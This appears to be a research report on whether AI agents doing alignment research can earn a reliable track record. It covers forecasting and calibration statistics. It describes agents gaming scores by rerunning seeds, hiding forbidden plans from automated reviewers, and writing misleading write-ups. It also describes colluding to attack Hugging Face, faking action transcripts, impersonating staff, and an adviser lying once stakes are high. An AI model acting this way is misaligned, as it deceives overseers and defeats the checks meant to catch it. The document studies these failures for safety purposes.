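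One experiment came closer to the plan in which each agent aligns its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was trying to improve the Petri score, so the 65% is not an independent check like the earlier audits. The result also covers only the ten faults that Petri tested for.

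#### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the ten faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

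The people submitted a single idea and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that picking the highest of so many noisy scores exaggerates the agents' lead, and they don't treat the comparison as direct. The scoring also made it hard for a first attempt to succeed, because an idea that improved all but one of the benchmarks scored zero. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities.

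The size of the agents' lead over human researchers depends on which results are compared. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average across several runs, while six researchers averaged 20%. These averages compare the winning methods from the agents' long searches with the researchers' typical first ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

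In another test, the agents started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 from their own ideas, and the two groups of runs did about equally well. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that current agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them. However, the agents in both groups relied heavily on the same survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used one known technique. The agents may have needed little guidance because people had already worked out the main approach.

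#### Cheating and corrections

Most of the agents the monitor caught cheating were resubmitting an unchanged model, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten of the 39 cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer that approved each method. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one cheating entry reached the top three among entries for the same fault, and none became a method that the study reported.

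The monitor read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because when Opus 4.8 plans to cheat, it still tends to say so in its reasoning, though future models may not. The agents also had little incentive to hide their cheating, since nothing in the study trained them to evade the monitor.

Chen and colleagues have narrowed their claims since first publishing the work in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and applies only to "well-characterized" failures. In the abstract, they now say general ability is "largely" preserved and call the human methods "one-shot". They originally wrote in the introduction that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The revised introduction refers to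 benchmarks and evaluations that people specified in advance, which is more accurate because fallible humans chose the benchmarks.

### Why these results were easy to check

Scoring a method was quick in both studies. Training took less than two hours in the first and about half an hour in the second, so an agent could try many ideas a day and drop the ones that failed. A bad idea wasted little more than computing time. The researchers could also hold back data and test a method on questions that the agent that invented it had never seen.

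Most importantly, the experimenters could already recognise success. In the weak-to-strong study, they knew the correct answers and hid them from the agents. Nobody would have such answers in the situation the study imitates, where the student knows more than its human supervisors. The agents showed they can find a good training method when someone else can score it, but a developer would need to rely on the method in cases where no one can score it.

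Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. They say there is no comparable score for problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, and they cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that both people and agents can miss errors on such tasks. They regard benchmarked faults as a comparatively safe place to start. New or very rare faults have no benchmark yet, so the agents would have no score to improve.

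### Rediscovering a known method

Agents do worse when they have to decide what is worth trying. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique people had recently published that trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The first two models in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

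Epoch AI could compare the models' techniques with the human one, so this task was also easier to check than most research. On a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. That fell to 15% when the reviewers compared the methods at equal running times and counted only the legitimate part of the improvement. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

The agents' write-ups gave a different impression. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left out its own. Both write-ups described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or closely followed earlier work. Owen and Bye say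 the write-ups weren't directly untrue. They say it is unclear how much of the behaviour was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but a person would have to check everything in either case.

Owen and Bye also tested two newer models that had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a method derived from a partial version of the human technique. It never mentioned the technique, though it had searched its starting code for the technique's abbreviation. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model fully solved the task, so executing a known idea was still an obstacle.

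Rerunning an experiment to get a lucky score is the closest thing in this record to a fault that people have followed over time. Wen and colleagues saw agents built on Opus 4.6 picking random seeds that happened to score well. Chen and colleagues found Opus 4.8 doing something similar 26 times, and Epoch AI then found it in a newer Anthropic model and one from OpenAI. The experimenters had known about the problem since at least April, and it persisted through several changes of model. It can inflate any score with some randomness in it, which includes most scores in machine learning.

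### Open questions, graded by the people who asked them

A harder test is to give an agent a question that has no agreed measure of success. Some developers have judged the results by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, for example, the developers of The AI Scientist entered three papers from a later version of the system in a workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Peer review is noisy, however. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

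In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used another approach, called a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for running the model and further credits for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. Because they had spent months on the same questions, an argument that was merely plausible was unlikely to impress them.

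The first question, about how far people can identify and control the personas of language models, is close to alignment research. The second was about a way to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators asked beforehand who answered, nine expected the agents to hit errors they could not get past. The researchers had to step in for only one such obstacle, a bug in the software that ran the agents. The agents' initial hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors.

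Their judgement was much worse. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned them when the results were poor. In the personas project, the agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

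The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and the strict reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Its final reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later thought most serious, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the same basic approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether the strict reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

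Unlike Epoch AI, they found no significant cheating. They read the agents' logs and code and saw no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments. In the personas project, the agent gave up its main claim after a comparison it ran with a rival method overturned it. In the other project, a second experiment seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The results were reproducible, even though the conclusions did not follow from them. These agents may have cheated less because they had no numerical target that a lucky rerun could reach.

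The evidence is limited to two questions and five runs, including pilots. The reviewers were co-authors of the evaluation, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw almost all the same failures, so the failures are less likely to be due to a quirk of one model or its software. They released the reviews and plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

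### Papers about experiments that nobody ran as described

Someone who reads only the finished paper can miss even basic faults. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which presents a benchmark of open scientific problems, notes that a paper can seem sound even if its experiments never took place as described. It cites MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of machine-learning research in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results on roughly 80% of tasks.

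The newer benchmark produced similar figures. EconoTimes reports in *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) that researchers assessed 135 AI-written papers and found integrity problems in 114, or 84%. Only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity part of the review, and no paper met all the criteria scientists had set.

These papers cover many fields besides alignment, and an integrity defect need not change a paper's conclusion. The figures are also far higher than the 2.4% of cases in which Chen and colleagues caught cheating, partly because the studies counted different things. Chen and colleagues looked for attempts to break the rules, and another monitor had already rejected any method whose code differed from its description. Without that filter, more faults would reach the reader. A fault rate from one of these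 studies therefore can't be used as the rate for another.

### Reading the logs of long runs

Many of these findings depended on someone reading the agents' logs, which becomes harder as runs get longer. Chen and colleagues' agents produced records too long for a model to read at once, so their monitor examined them in pieces and combined the results. Only the suspicious records were read in full. Kirgis and colleagues had to ask their agents to rewrite both papers because the first versions were inscrutable.

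A team of agents can produce hundreds of submissions in less than a day, and their notes tend to become a shorthand that outsiders struggle to follow. Scores may rise steadily even when agents spend hours resubmitting the same work, and a run that looks like a failure may contain some useful research. People who ask an AI system to summarise the logs may find only what they thought to ask about. They can also copy an agent mid-run and ask the copy what it is trying to do, but it may not answer honestly.

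This affects d, the share of faults that a check catches. A human reader may notice an odd choice of data in a short paper, but in a run that lasts several days, the same choice may be one line among thousands, and its consequences may appear much later. So a clean record is weakest as evidence in the runs closest to real research.

### Failures outside research tasks

Some of the most serious failures have been found in tests of other skills. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, went to OpenAI to investigate with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

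OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, as part of a wider effort to fool it or tamper with it. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others, and together the agents did things that none could have done alone.

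This is a worse problem for a track record than copies independently making the same mistake, because one run can influence another. The agents also looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. They developed working techniques for faking records of their actions. The studies of research agents relied on transcripts to detect cheating, so METR's findings are a reason to protect transcripts from the agents being recorded.

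The investigation also gives an idea of how long it takes to establish what happened. The attack took place between 7 and 13 July. The investigators first arrived at OpenAI on 29 July and worked there for six days spread over nearly three weeks. They went back once to settle questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data, and again because the set of transcripts was incomplete. They published on 26 August, six weeks after the period they had studied. More investigators could have read more transcripts at once, but the gaps showed up only after someone had analysed the first set.

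In a smaller case, Epoch AI reported in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) that agents in an outside organisation's alignment evaluation had probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff in three events in October. The agents reached no private data. A research method's score wouldn't reveal conduct like this, so a record of an agent's reliability has to include incident reports as well as research results.

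### How soon people checked the work

The four main studies differ in who judged the work, but all the checks they report took place before publication.

| Study | Who or what judged the work | When |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | An automated scorer, then the authors | During the five-day run, with trials on other data and a larger model afterwards |
| Chen and colleagues | Automated benchmarks, audits and monitors | After each attempt, with audits and a scan for cheating after each run |
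| Owen and Bye | Epoch AI's reviewers, using a published human result | After the agents had submitted their work |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the original papers | After each six-day project |

Early checks can catch a fabricated result or a lucky score, but they can't show whether a method still works after months of further training or has side effects that appear only when many people use the model. The production trial on Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to testing this, but it involved only one method and produced no clear gain. Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues have released their code, so others can repeat the work and add evidence that more scored attempts would not provide.

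The record also leaves out the judgements a handover would depend on most. In these studies, people chose the faults, benchmarks or research questions and decided what the results meant. They never asked an agent to estimate whether a new model was safe, so the studies add no checked overall safety assessments to the record.

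## Predictions as evidence, and how long they take to resolve

An overall safety assessment is a forecast, but developers make too few to build a track record. During its research, an agent can make thousands of smaller forecasts about which experiments will succeed or how a model will behave. If it records them in advance, people can later compare its stated confidence with how often it was right.

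### Predicting a result and explaining it

Suppose a method for reducing deception works on a small model and fails on a larger one. A capable agent could explain convincingly why larger models resist the method, but it could have explained success on both models just as convincingly. Its explanation is therefore little evidence that it understands the cause.

Because a prediction can turn out wrong, a correct one can be evidence that an agent understands its subject. Suppose an agent that understands deception correctly predicts 90% of results about deception, while an agent that is guessing gets half of them right. Each correct prediction then favours understanding over guessing by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. Ten in a row, on independent questions, favour it by about 360 to 1. Easy questions provide much weaker evidence, because an agent with no special insight would get most of them right.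 The record also has to include every forecast, since an agent could otherwise make a thousand and publish only the successes.

The date of a forecast matters less than whether the forecaster had seen the outcome. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), OpenAI researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They updated their method after the model's release, so these were not strictly advance forecasts, but they froze the forecasts before looking at the data used to score them.

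Agents sometimes record predictions without being told to. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. In one variant, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it often wrote down the numbers it expected and the conditions under which it would stop a run. It used computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently as in the ordinary variant, although the uncertainty range included no gain. It also searched the literature more widely, so the predictions may not explain the difference.

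### Calibration and the Brier score

When a calibrated forecaster says 80%, the event happens about 80% of the time. The Brier score is a common measure of the overall quality of a set of forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The following table scores six invented forecasts about a new method for reducing deception.

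| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain appears again in a second training run | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| A benchmark the agent has not seen also improves | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| The method works on a model four times as large | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Instruction-following falls by less than five points | 0.8 | No | 0.64 |
| The gain survives further reinforcement learning | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
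| The method makes the model more sycophantic | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |

The squared errors add up to 1.20, so the Brier score is 0.20, slightly better than answering 50% every time. Two confident mistakes account for nearly all of that total.

Calibration does not require much knowledge. If 22% of training runs cause a certain fault, a forecaster who answers 22% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which runs will cause it. This forecaster's Brier score would be 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. A forecaster can therefore score well below 0.25 on rare events just by knowing they are rare.

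The score also changes little when a forecaster is moderately overconfident. Someone who says 80% and is right 70% of the time scores 0.22 on average, and would score 0.21 by saying 70%. A difference this small is easy to miss in a short record.

### How many forecasts it takes

A statistician can calculate how many resolved forecasts would expose this overconfidence. Let p₀ be the stated probability, 0.8, and p₁ the true success rate, 0.7. The test should wrongly reject a calibrated forecaster only 5% of the time (the significance level) and catch the overconfident one 80% of the time (the power). In a normal distribution, these requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations, which gives

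n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The numerator is 0.784 + 0.386, or 1.17. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 137 forecasts. A calibrated forecaster would get about 110 of them right and the overconfident one about 96. The test rejects the forecaster's claim to be calibrated if 100 or fewer of the forecasts come true.

The number depends heavily on the size of the error and the confidence of the forecasts:

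| Stated probability | True success rate | Resolved forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86 |
| 80% | 70% | 137 |
| 80% | 75% | 528 |
| 99% | 98% | About 980 |

The last row is the closest to a safety assessment. A forecaster who says 99% and is right 98% of the time is wrong twice as often as claimed, but people would need almost a thousand resolved forecasts to detect this reliably.

These numbers assume the forecasts are independent. An agent that makes 137 forecasts about one new model may get many of them wrong for the same reason, such as a change in how the developer trained it. By the formula for correlated outputs, a correlation of 0.01 limits the effective number of forecasts to 100, however many the agent makes. To reach an effective number of 137, the agent would need to forecast the behaviour of several models, or choose questions that have less in common.

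### From tomorrow to never

An agent can make all 137 forecasts in one day. But if they are about whether methods will still work 18 months from now, none of them counts as evidence until then, and running more copies of the agent doesn't shorten the wait.

Questions with a deadline, such as whether a method will fail within 18 months, can resolve early only if the event happens. Suppose an agent gives each of 137 methods a 10% chance of failing in that period. After three months, the only resolved forecasts will be for methods that failed, so the agent will look far too optimistic even if it is perfectly calibrated. People have to wait for the deadline or use a statistical technique that accounts for the unresolved forecasts.

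Alignment claims differ greatly in how soon anyone can check them.

| Kind of claim | Example | When people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The result of an experiment run tomorrow | Training on this dataset will make the model more sycophantic | Within hours or days |
| Behaviour in the next model | This method will still reduce deception in the next model | After the developer trains it, perhaps months later |
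| Behaviour after wide deployment | Fewer than 2 in 100,000 replies will show a certain fault | After release, once enough people have used the model |
| A claim with no agreed test | This definition of agency is the right one for alignment research | Possibly never |

The claim that a model is not scheming resolves as false if someone catches the model scheming, but it never resolves as true. A forecaster could replace it with a dated claim, such as "no investigator will find evidence of scheming by June 2028", but that claim would also come true if the model schemed and hid it well.

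Some forecasts never resolve because people act on them. Williams and colleagues could check their estimates because OpenAI released the models. If an estimate is alarming enough to stop a release, nobody finds out how the model would have behaved with real users. The record then contains only forecasts reassuring enough for the developer to release the model, so it can't show whether the agent raises false alarms.

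### Hard to check, or hard to check now

Greenblatt writes in an essay for Redwood Research that on hard-to-check tasks, people working with current AI systems often think they are making good progress and later realise that the work was much less useful than it seemed. One reply to Greenblatt was that "hard to check" often means "hard to check now". A strategy memo may be impossible to evaluate on the day an agent writes it, but six months later people know which of its predictions came true and what happened when they followed its advice. AI companies already receive some delayed evidence, such as complaints that arrive weeks after a conversation, and they could collect more by having the AI system ask users later what had worked.

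This is a good argument for keeping old outputs and returning to them. Greenblatt's complaint supports it, since people did eventually notice that the work was poor. But the outcome of one memo is weak evidence about the reasoning behind it, because luck also affects whether advice works. To judge the reasoning, people would need many memos with definite predictions, and each prediction would take months to resolve.

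For conceptual research, waiting may not help at all. Experts who disagree about whether a research agenda is promising, or whether an interpretability claim makes sense, can still disagree two years later. The reply to Greenblatt accepted this limit and said it applies to most of the tasks that matter for a handover.

The history of physics suggests that resolving a question can require a way to test it and a better theory, as well as time. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an aether. Bowkis and colleagues recount how this belief gave way after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Nobody could have said in 1850 how long this would take. Bowkis and colleagues add that alignment researchers may not be able to rely on such slow correction. If an assessment is too optimistic, the developer may deploy a misaligned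 system before anyone finds the mistake.

### How well AI systems forecast world events

On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which both answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened. A gap of 0.26 therefore means the bots' probabilities for the true outcomes were typically about 0.3% lower. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, which means the bots' probabilities were typically about 18% lower.

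Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. On another benchmark, AI models have likely matched superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Adding more bots did not improve the forecasts. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, while the team of ten nearly matched them. A developer who averaged the forecasts of many mediocre research agents might see the same effect.

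These contests also show how slowly a record grows. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions, and warns that luck strongly affects the results. Fifty questions is far fewer than the 137 needed to detect even a ten-point calibration error. Wilson compares results from six seasons over two years, but the bots changed so much in that time that the results are better evidence of progress in AI forecasting than of any one system's reliability.

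Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that Metaculus's tournament questions are all short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point is sound. A bot that forecasts the next three months well may not forecast the next 18 months well, and it will take 18 months to find out.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

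Experiments resolve much faster than world events, and AI systems have become better at predicting experimental results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would work better. Leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that retrieved relevant papers.

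More recent models have a useful but limited ability to predict experimental results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks. Half were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then saw the idea and the code for each change and predicted the resulting score.

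Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five models, correctly predicted 82% of the time whether the score would rise or fall. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). The weakest model, Kimi K3, got the direction right 69% of the time and accounted for 13% of the variation. All five underestimated large effects. For example, when a change had an effect of two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2.

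Forecasting accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's forecasts accounted for 94% of the variation on a task about toxic comments, but only 39% on one about dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 81% on one task to 2% on another. An agent's average forecasting score can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular kind of experiment.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether models were too optimistic about their own ideas, and found no sign of it. Such optimism would be a serious problem for agents that assess their own research. However, the models were predicting a score that a program would soon calculate, and agents may be less impartial when nobody will check their claims.

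Jaffe and Sherburn tested models' predictions on 1,173 experiments from their own benchmark, giving each model the results of earlier experiments in the same run. They compared the models with the simple rule of predicting no change in the score. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different results. Models have closed about half the gap between the simple rule's error and a perfect forecaster's. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030.

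An agent has to allow for noise between runs when it decides whether a prediction came true. The strongest human researchers in *TasteVal* began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An agent that rarely repeats experiments could count a lucky run as a successful prediction.

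Experience of similar experiments seems to matter more than extra thought. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experimental records from nine research settings and measured how well a model's ranking of untried changes matched the real ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average was 0.51 when the model had no records and 0.77 when it had records from the same setting. Records from other settings also helped, but less.

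In one setting, Wang and colleagues raised the model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest, and the match improved only from 0.61 to 0.65. Keeping effort at the lowest level but giving the model records of past experiments raised it to 0.89. The weakest of 13 models with records did better than the strongest without them. More reasoning was a poor substitute for these records, which took more than 170,000 hours of computing on advanced chips to produce. Many chips can share that work, but only if the experiments don't depend on one another's results.

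### Predicting misalignment

Predicting whether training will make a model misaligned is closer to what a safety assessment requires. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether training a certain model on a certain dataset will noticeably increase a fault such as deception or sycophancy. They tested the forecasters on the five most capable models in the benchmark and on datasets kept out of the forecasters' training, to imitate forecasting for a new and stronger model.

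When asked directly, leading models did about as well as chance on a version of the test in which half the answers were yes. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51%. Models that forecast their own behaviour did slightly worse than chance.

A specialised system did better. An AI agent read the dataset, and another model rated how strongly and broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combined the ratings with how common the fault was and how often the target model already showed it. The system was right about 70% of the time on the balanced version and had a Brier score of 0.134 on the full test, where lower is better. About 22% of the answers in the full test were yes, so a forecaster who always said 22% would have scored about 0.17.

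Chen, Lee and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four pieces of information. It ranked the cases by risk almost as well as the specialised system, but its probabilities were less accurate than always answering 22%, with a Brier score of 0.206. The specialised system had learned to assign probabilities from the results of earlier training runs, and its accuracy stopped improving after about 1,000 examples.

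Forecasts about deployed models take longer to check. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They used these rates to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For prohibited content, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts.

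Predicting the actual rates was harder. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their GPT-5.4 forecasts would be more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model, but the results did not support it. Their worst forecast was for a fault called calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system. They could isolate this cause only after GPT-5.4 was released, by comparing the simulation with real use.

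A developer that made 20 such forecasts for each release would need seven releases to collect 137, even if the forecasts were independent. The four releases in the study produced data from August 2025 to March 2026, so at that pace seven releases would take more than a year.

### Predicting a test of honesty

An agent could have an excellent record on all these questions and still not know whether a model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues consider training agents to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that the agents will become good at designing experiments that reveal dishonesty. The two tasks seem closely related, and learning to predict the results might require a detailed understanding of what drives a model's behaviour. But the agent learns only how models behave in those tests, which may not measure honesty well.

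The same objection applies to a track record of predictions. An agent's correct forecasts of MASK scores can't establish that MASK measures deception, no matter how many there are.

The forecasts in *Alignment Forecasting* had this problem because they concerned answers to multiple-choice questions, which Chen, Lee and colleagues describe as a proxy for real misbehaviour. When they used the forecasts to remove suspicious training examples, models gave fewer misaligned answers to those questions, but in longer conversations run by Petri, the automated audit, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. The forecaster was well calibrated on the multiple-choice test, but it remained unclear how well it could predict behaviour outside that test.

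One partial remedy is to ask agents to predict the results of tests unlike the ones they have practised on, including tests that other people design later. An agent that had learned only the quirks of MASK should do badly on these. The remedy doesn't address behaviour that no available test can reveal.

Predictions might more directly test how well agents combine correlated evidence, the other task that Bowkis and colleagues consider central to safety assessments. They propose testing agents on sets of related events. Suppose an agent has ten findings, each with a 90% chance of holding up. If the findings are independent, the chance that all ten hold up is about 35%. If they all depend on one assumption and are otherwise sound, that chance is 90%. Asking the agent for the probability that all ten will hold up tests whether it understands how they are connected. But each group of ten findings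 produces only one such forecast, so collecting 137 forecasts would take 1,370 findings that people can eventually check.

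## Why a good record may not carry over to the next task

An automated alignment researcher with a long record of sound outputs and well-calibrated forecasts may still be unreliable on work that nobody has checked. That work may differ from everything in the record, for example because people have no way to check the answer or because far more depends on it. The agent may have behaved well only while good behaviour served some other purpose. The developer may also have replaced the agent with a newer model by the time the record is long enough to mean much.

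### Feedback that is too dangerous to collect

Most sciences can tolerate unreliable judgement because researchers build on hypotheses, find that some fail and revise them. Bowkis and colleagues credit this process with the progress of physics, despite many poor judgements by individual physicists. It works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. A field can also become less reliable for a while, and its researchers may not be able to tell whether most of its current findings are right.

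The most direct test of a claim in alignment research may be to deploy the model, which could cause the disaster the claim was supposed to rule out. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that alignment lacks the safe feedback loops needed to correct errors, so agents have to get the hardest judgements right the first time.

Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but if the drug is lethal, researchers find out only after it has killed someone. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not hold in people. Griffin also contributed to the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so the two accounts are not independent.

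The same trade-off exists in research on making AI more capable, but it is milder. Griffin imagines training a system to make money by trading with a virtual wallet, then with a real one, and then to raise a company's value by any legal means. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more risk, but the risk rises gradually, and a reckless company could survive several failures. Even vague tasks eventually have measurable effects. For example, a good research idea should lead to better benchmark scores.

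Griffin raises the possibility that alignment has no such middle ground between a safe benchmark and a catastrophe. He thinks much depends on whether people can find alignment tasks where feedback is fairly safe and direct.

A track record can include only tasks on which it was practical to collect feedback. Developers also train and repair their agents on these tasks, since they can fix only the failures they find. The record therefore covers the work on which the agent has been corrected most, and the agent's fault rate is probably higher on other tasks.

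An agent's behaviour can change sharply when a task is beyond its ability. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A record built only on solvable tasks would not have predicted either figure. An alignment problem too hard for an agent would resemble these tasks, except that people might not know it was too hard.

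Models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that this is because people can recognise good writing, so human feedback can teach it directly. This success may therefore not show that competence spreads from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones, and human feedback doesn't help with tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

The successes of alignment research may be similarly unrepresentative. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an online essay, argues that researchers have so far met only the easy version, because every misaligned persona they have found was easy to recognise as misaligned. The ten faults that agents reduced in the study by Chen and colleagues were also easy to recognise, since each already had public benchmarks.

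Carlsmith is more optimistic about empirical alignment research because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. He accepts that this research is harder to evaluate than a task where the agent only has to raise a number. His argument is convincing for the next interpretability experiment, where a mistake can usually be corrected by running another experiment, but less so for a decision to deploy, where a mistake could be irreversible.

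### An adviser who waits

Even when people can check every answer, a record on minor tasks may be a poor guide to behavior on a major one. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied how someone should decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. Only the adviser's actions can show that it is reliable, so it benefits from building a reputation. In some situations, it then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

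*Honestly Dishonest*, a later paper on strategic communication, summarises Sobel's setup. An adviser and a decision-maker meet a fixed number of times. The adviser is either a friend, who shares the decision-maker's aims, or an enemy, whose aims are opposite. An enemy may tell the truth to pass for a friend, because a known enemy has no influence.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why an enemy might wait before lying. Suppose it expects 100 routine questions and then one safety assessment. It loses 1 point for each honest answer to a routine question, because the answer helps the other side. It gains 1 point if it lies on a routine question, but people discover the lie and never consult it again. It would gain 1,000 points by lying in the safety assessment.

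- If the enemy lies on the first question, it gains 1 point.
- If it waits for the assessment, it gains 1,000 − 100 = 900 points.

The enemy therefore answers all 100 routine questions truthfully, as a friend would. Another 100 routine questions wouldn't expose it either, because waiting would still be worth 800 points. But if the enemy sees only a 10% chance of being asked for the assessment, waiting is worth 0.1 × 1,000 − 100 = 0 points, and it lies on the first question. Routine work is therefore most revealing when the adviser doesn't expect it to lead to anything important. Under most plans for automated alignment, however, agents do the routine research first and make the important judgements later.

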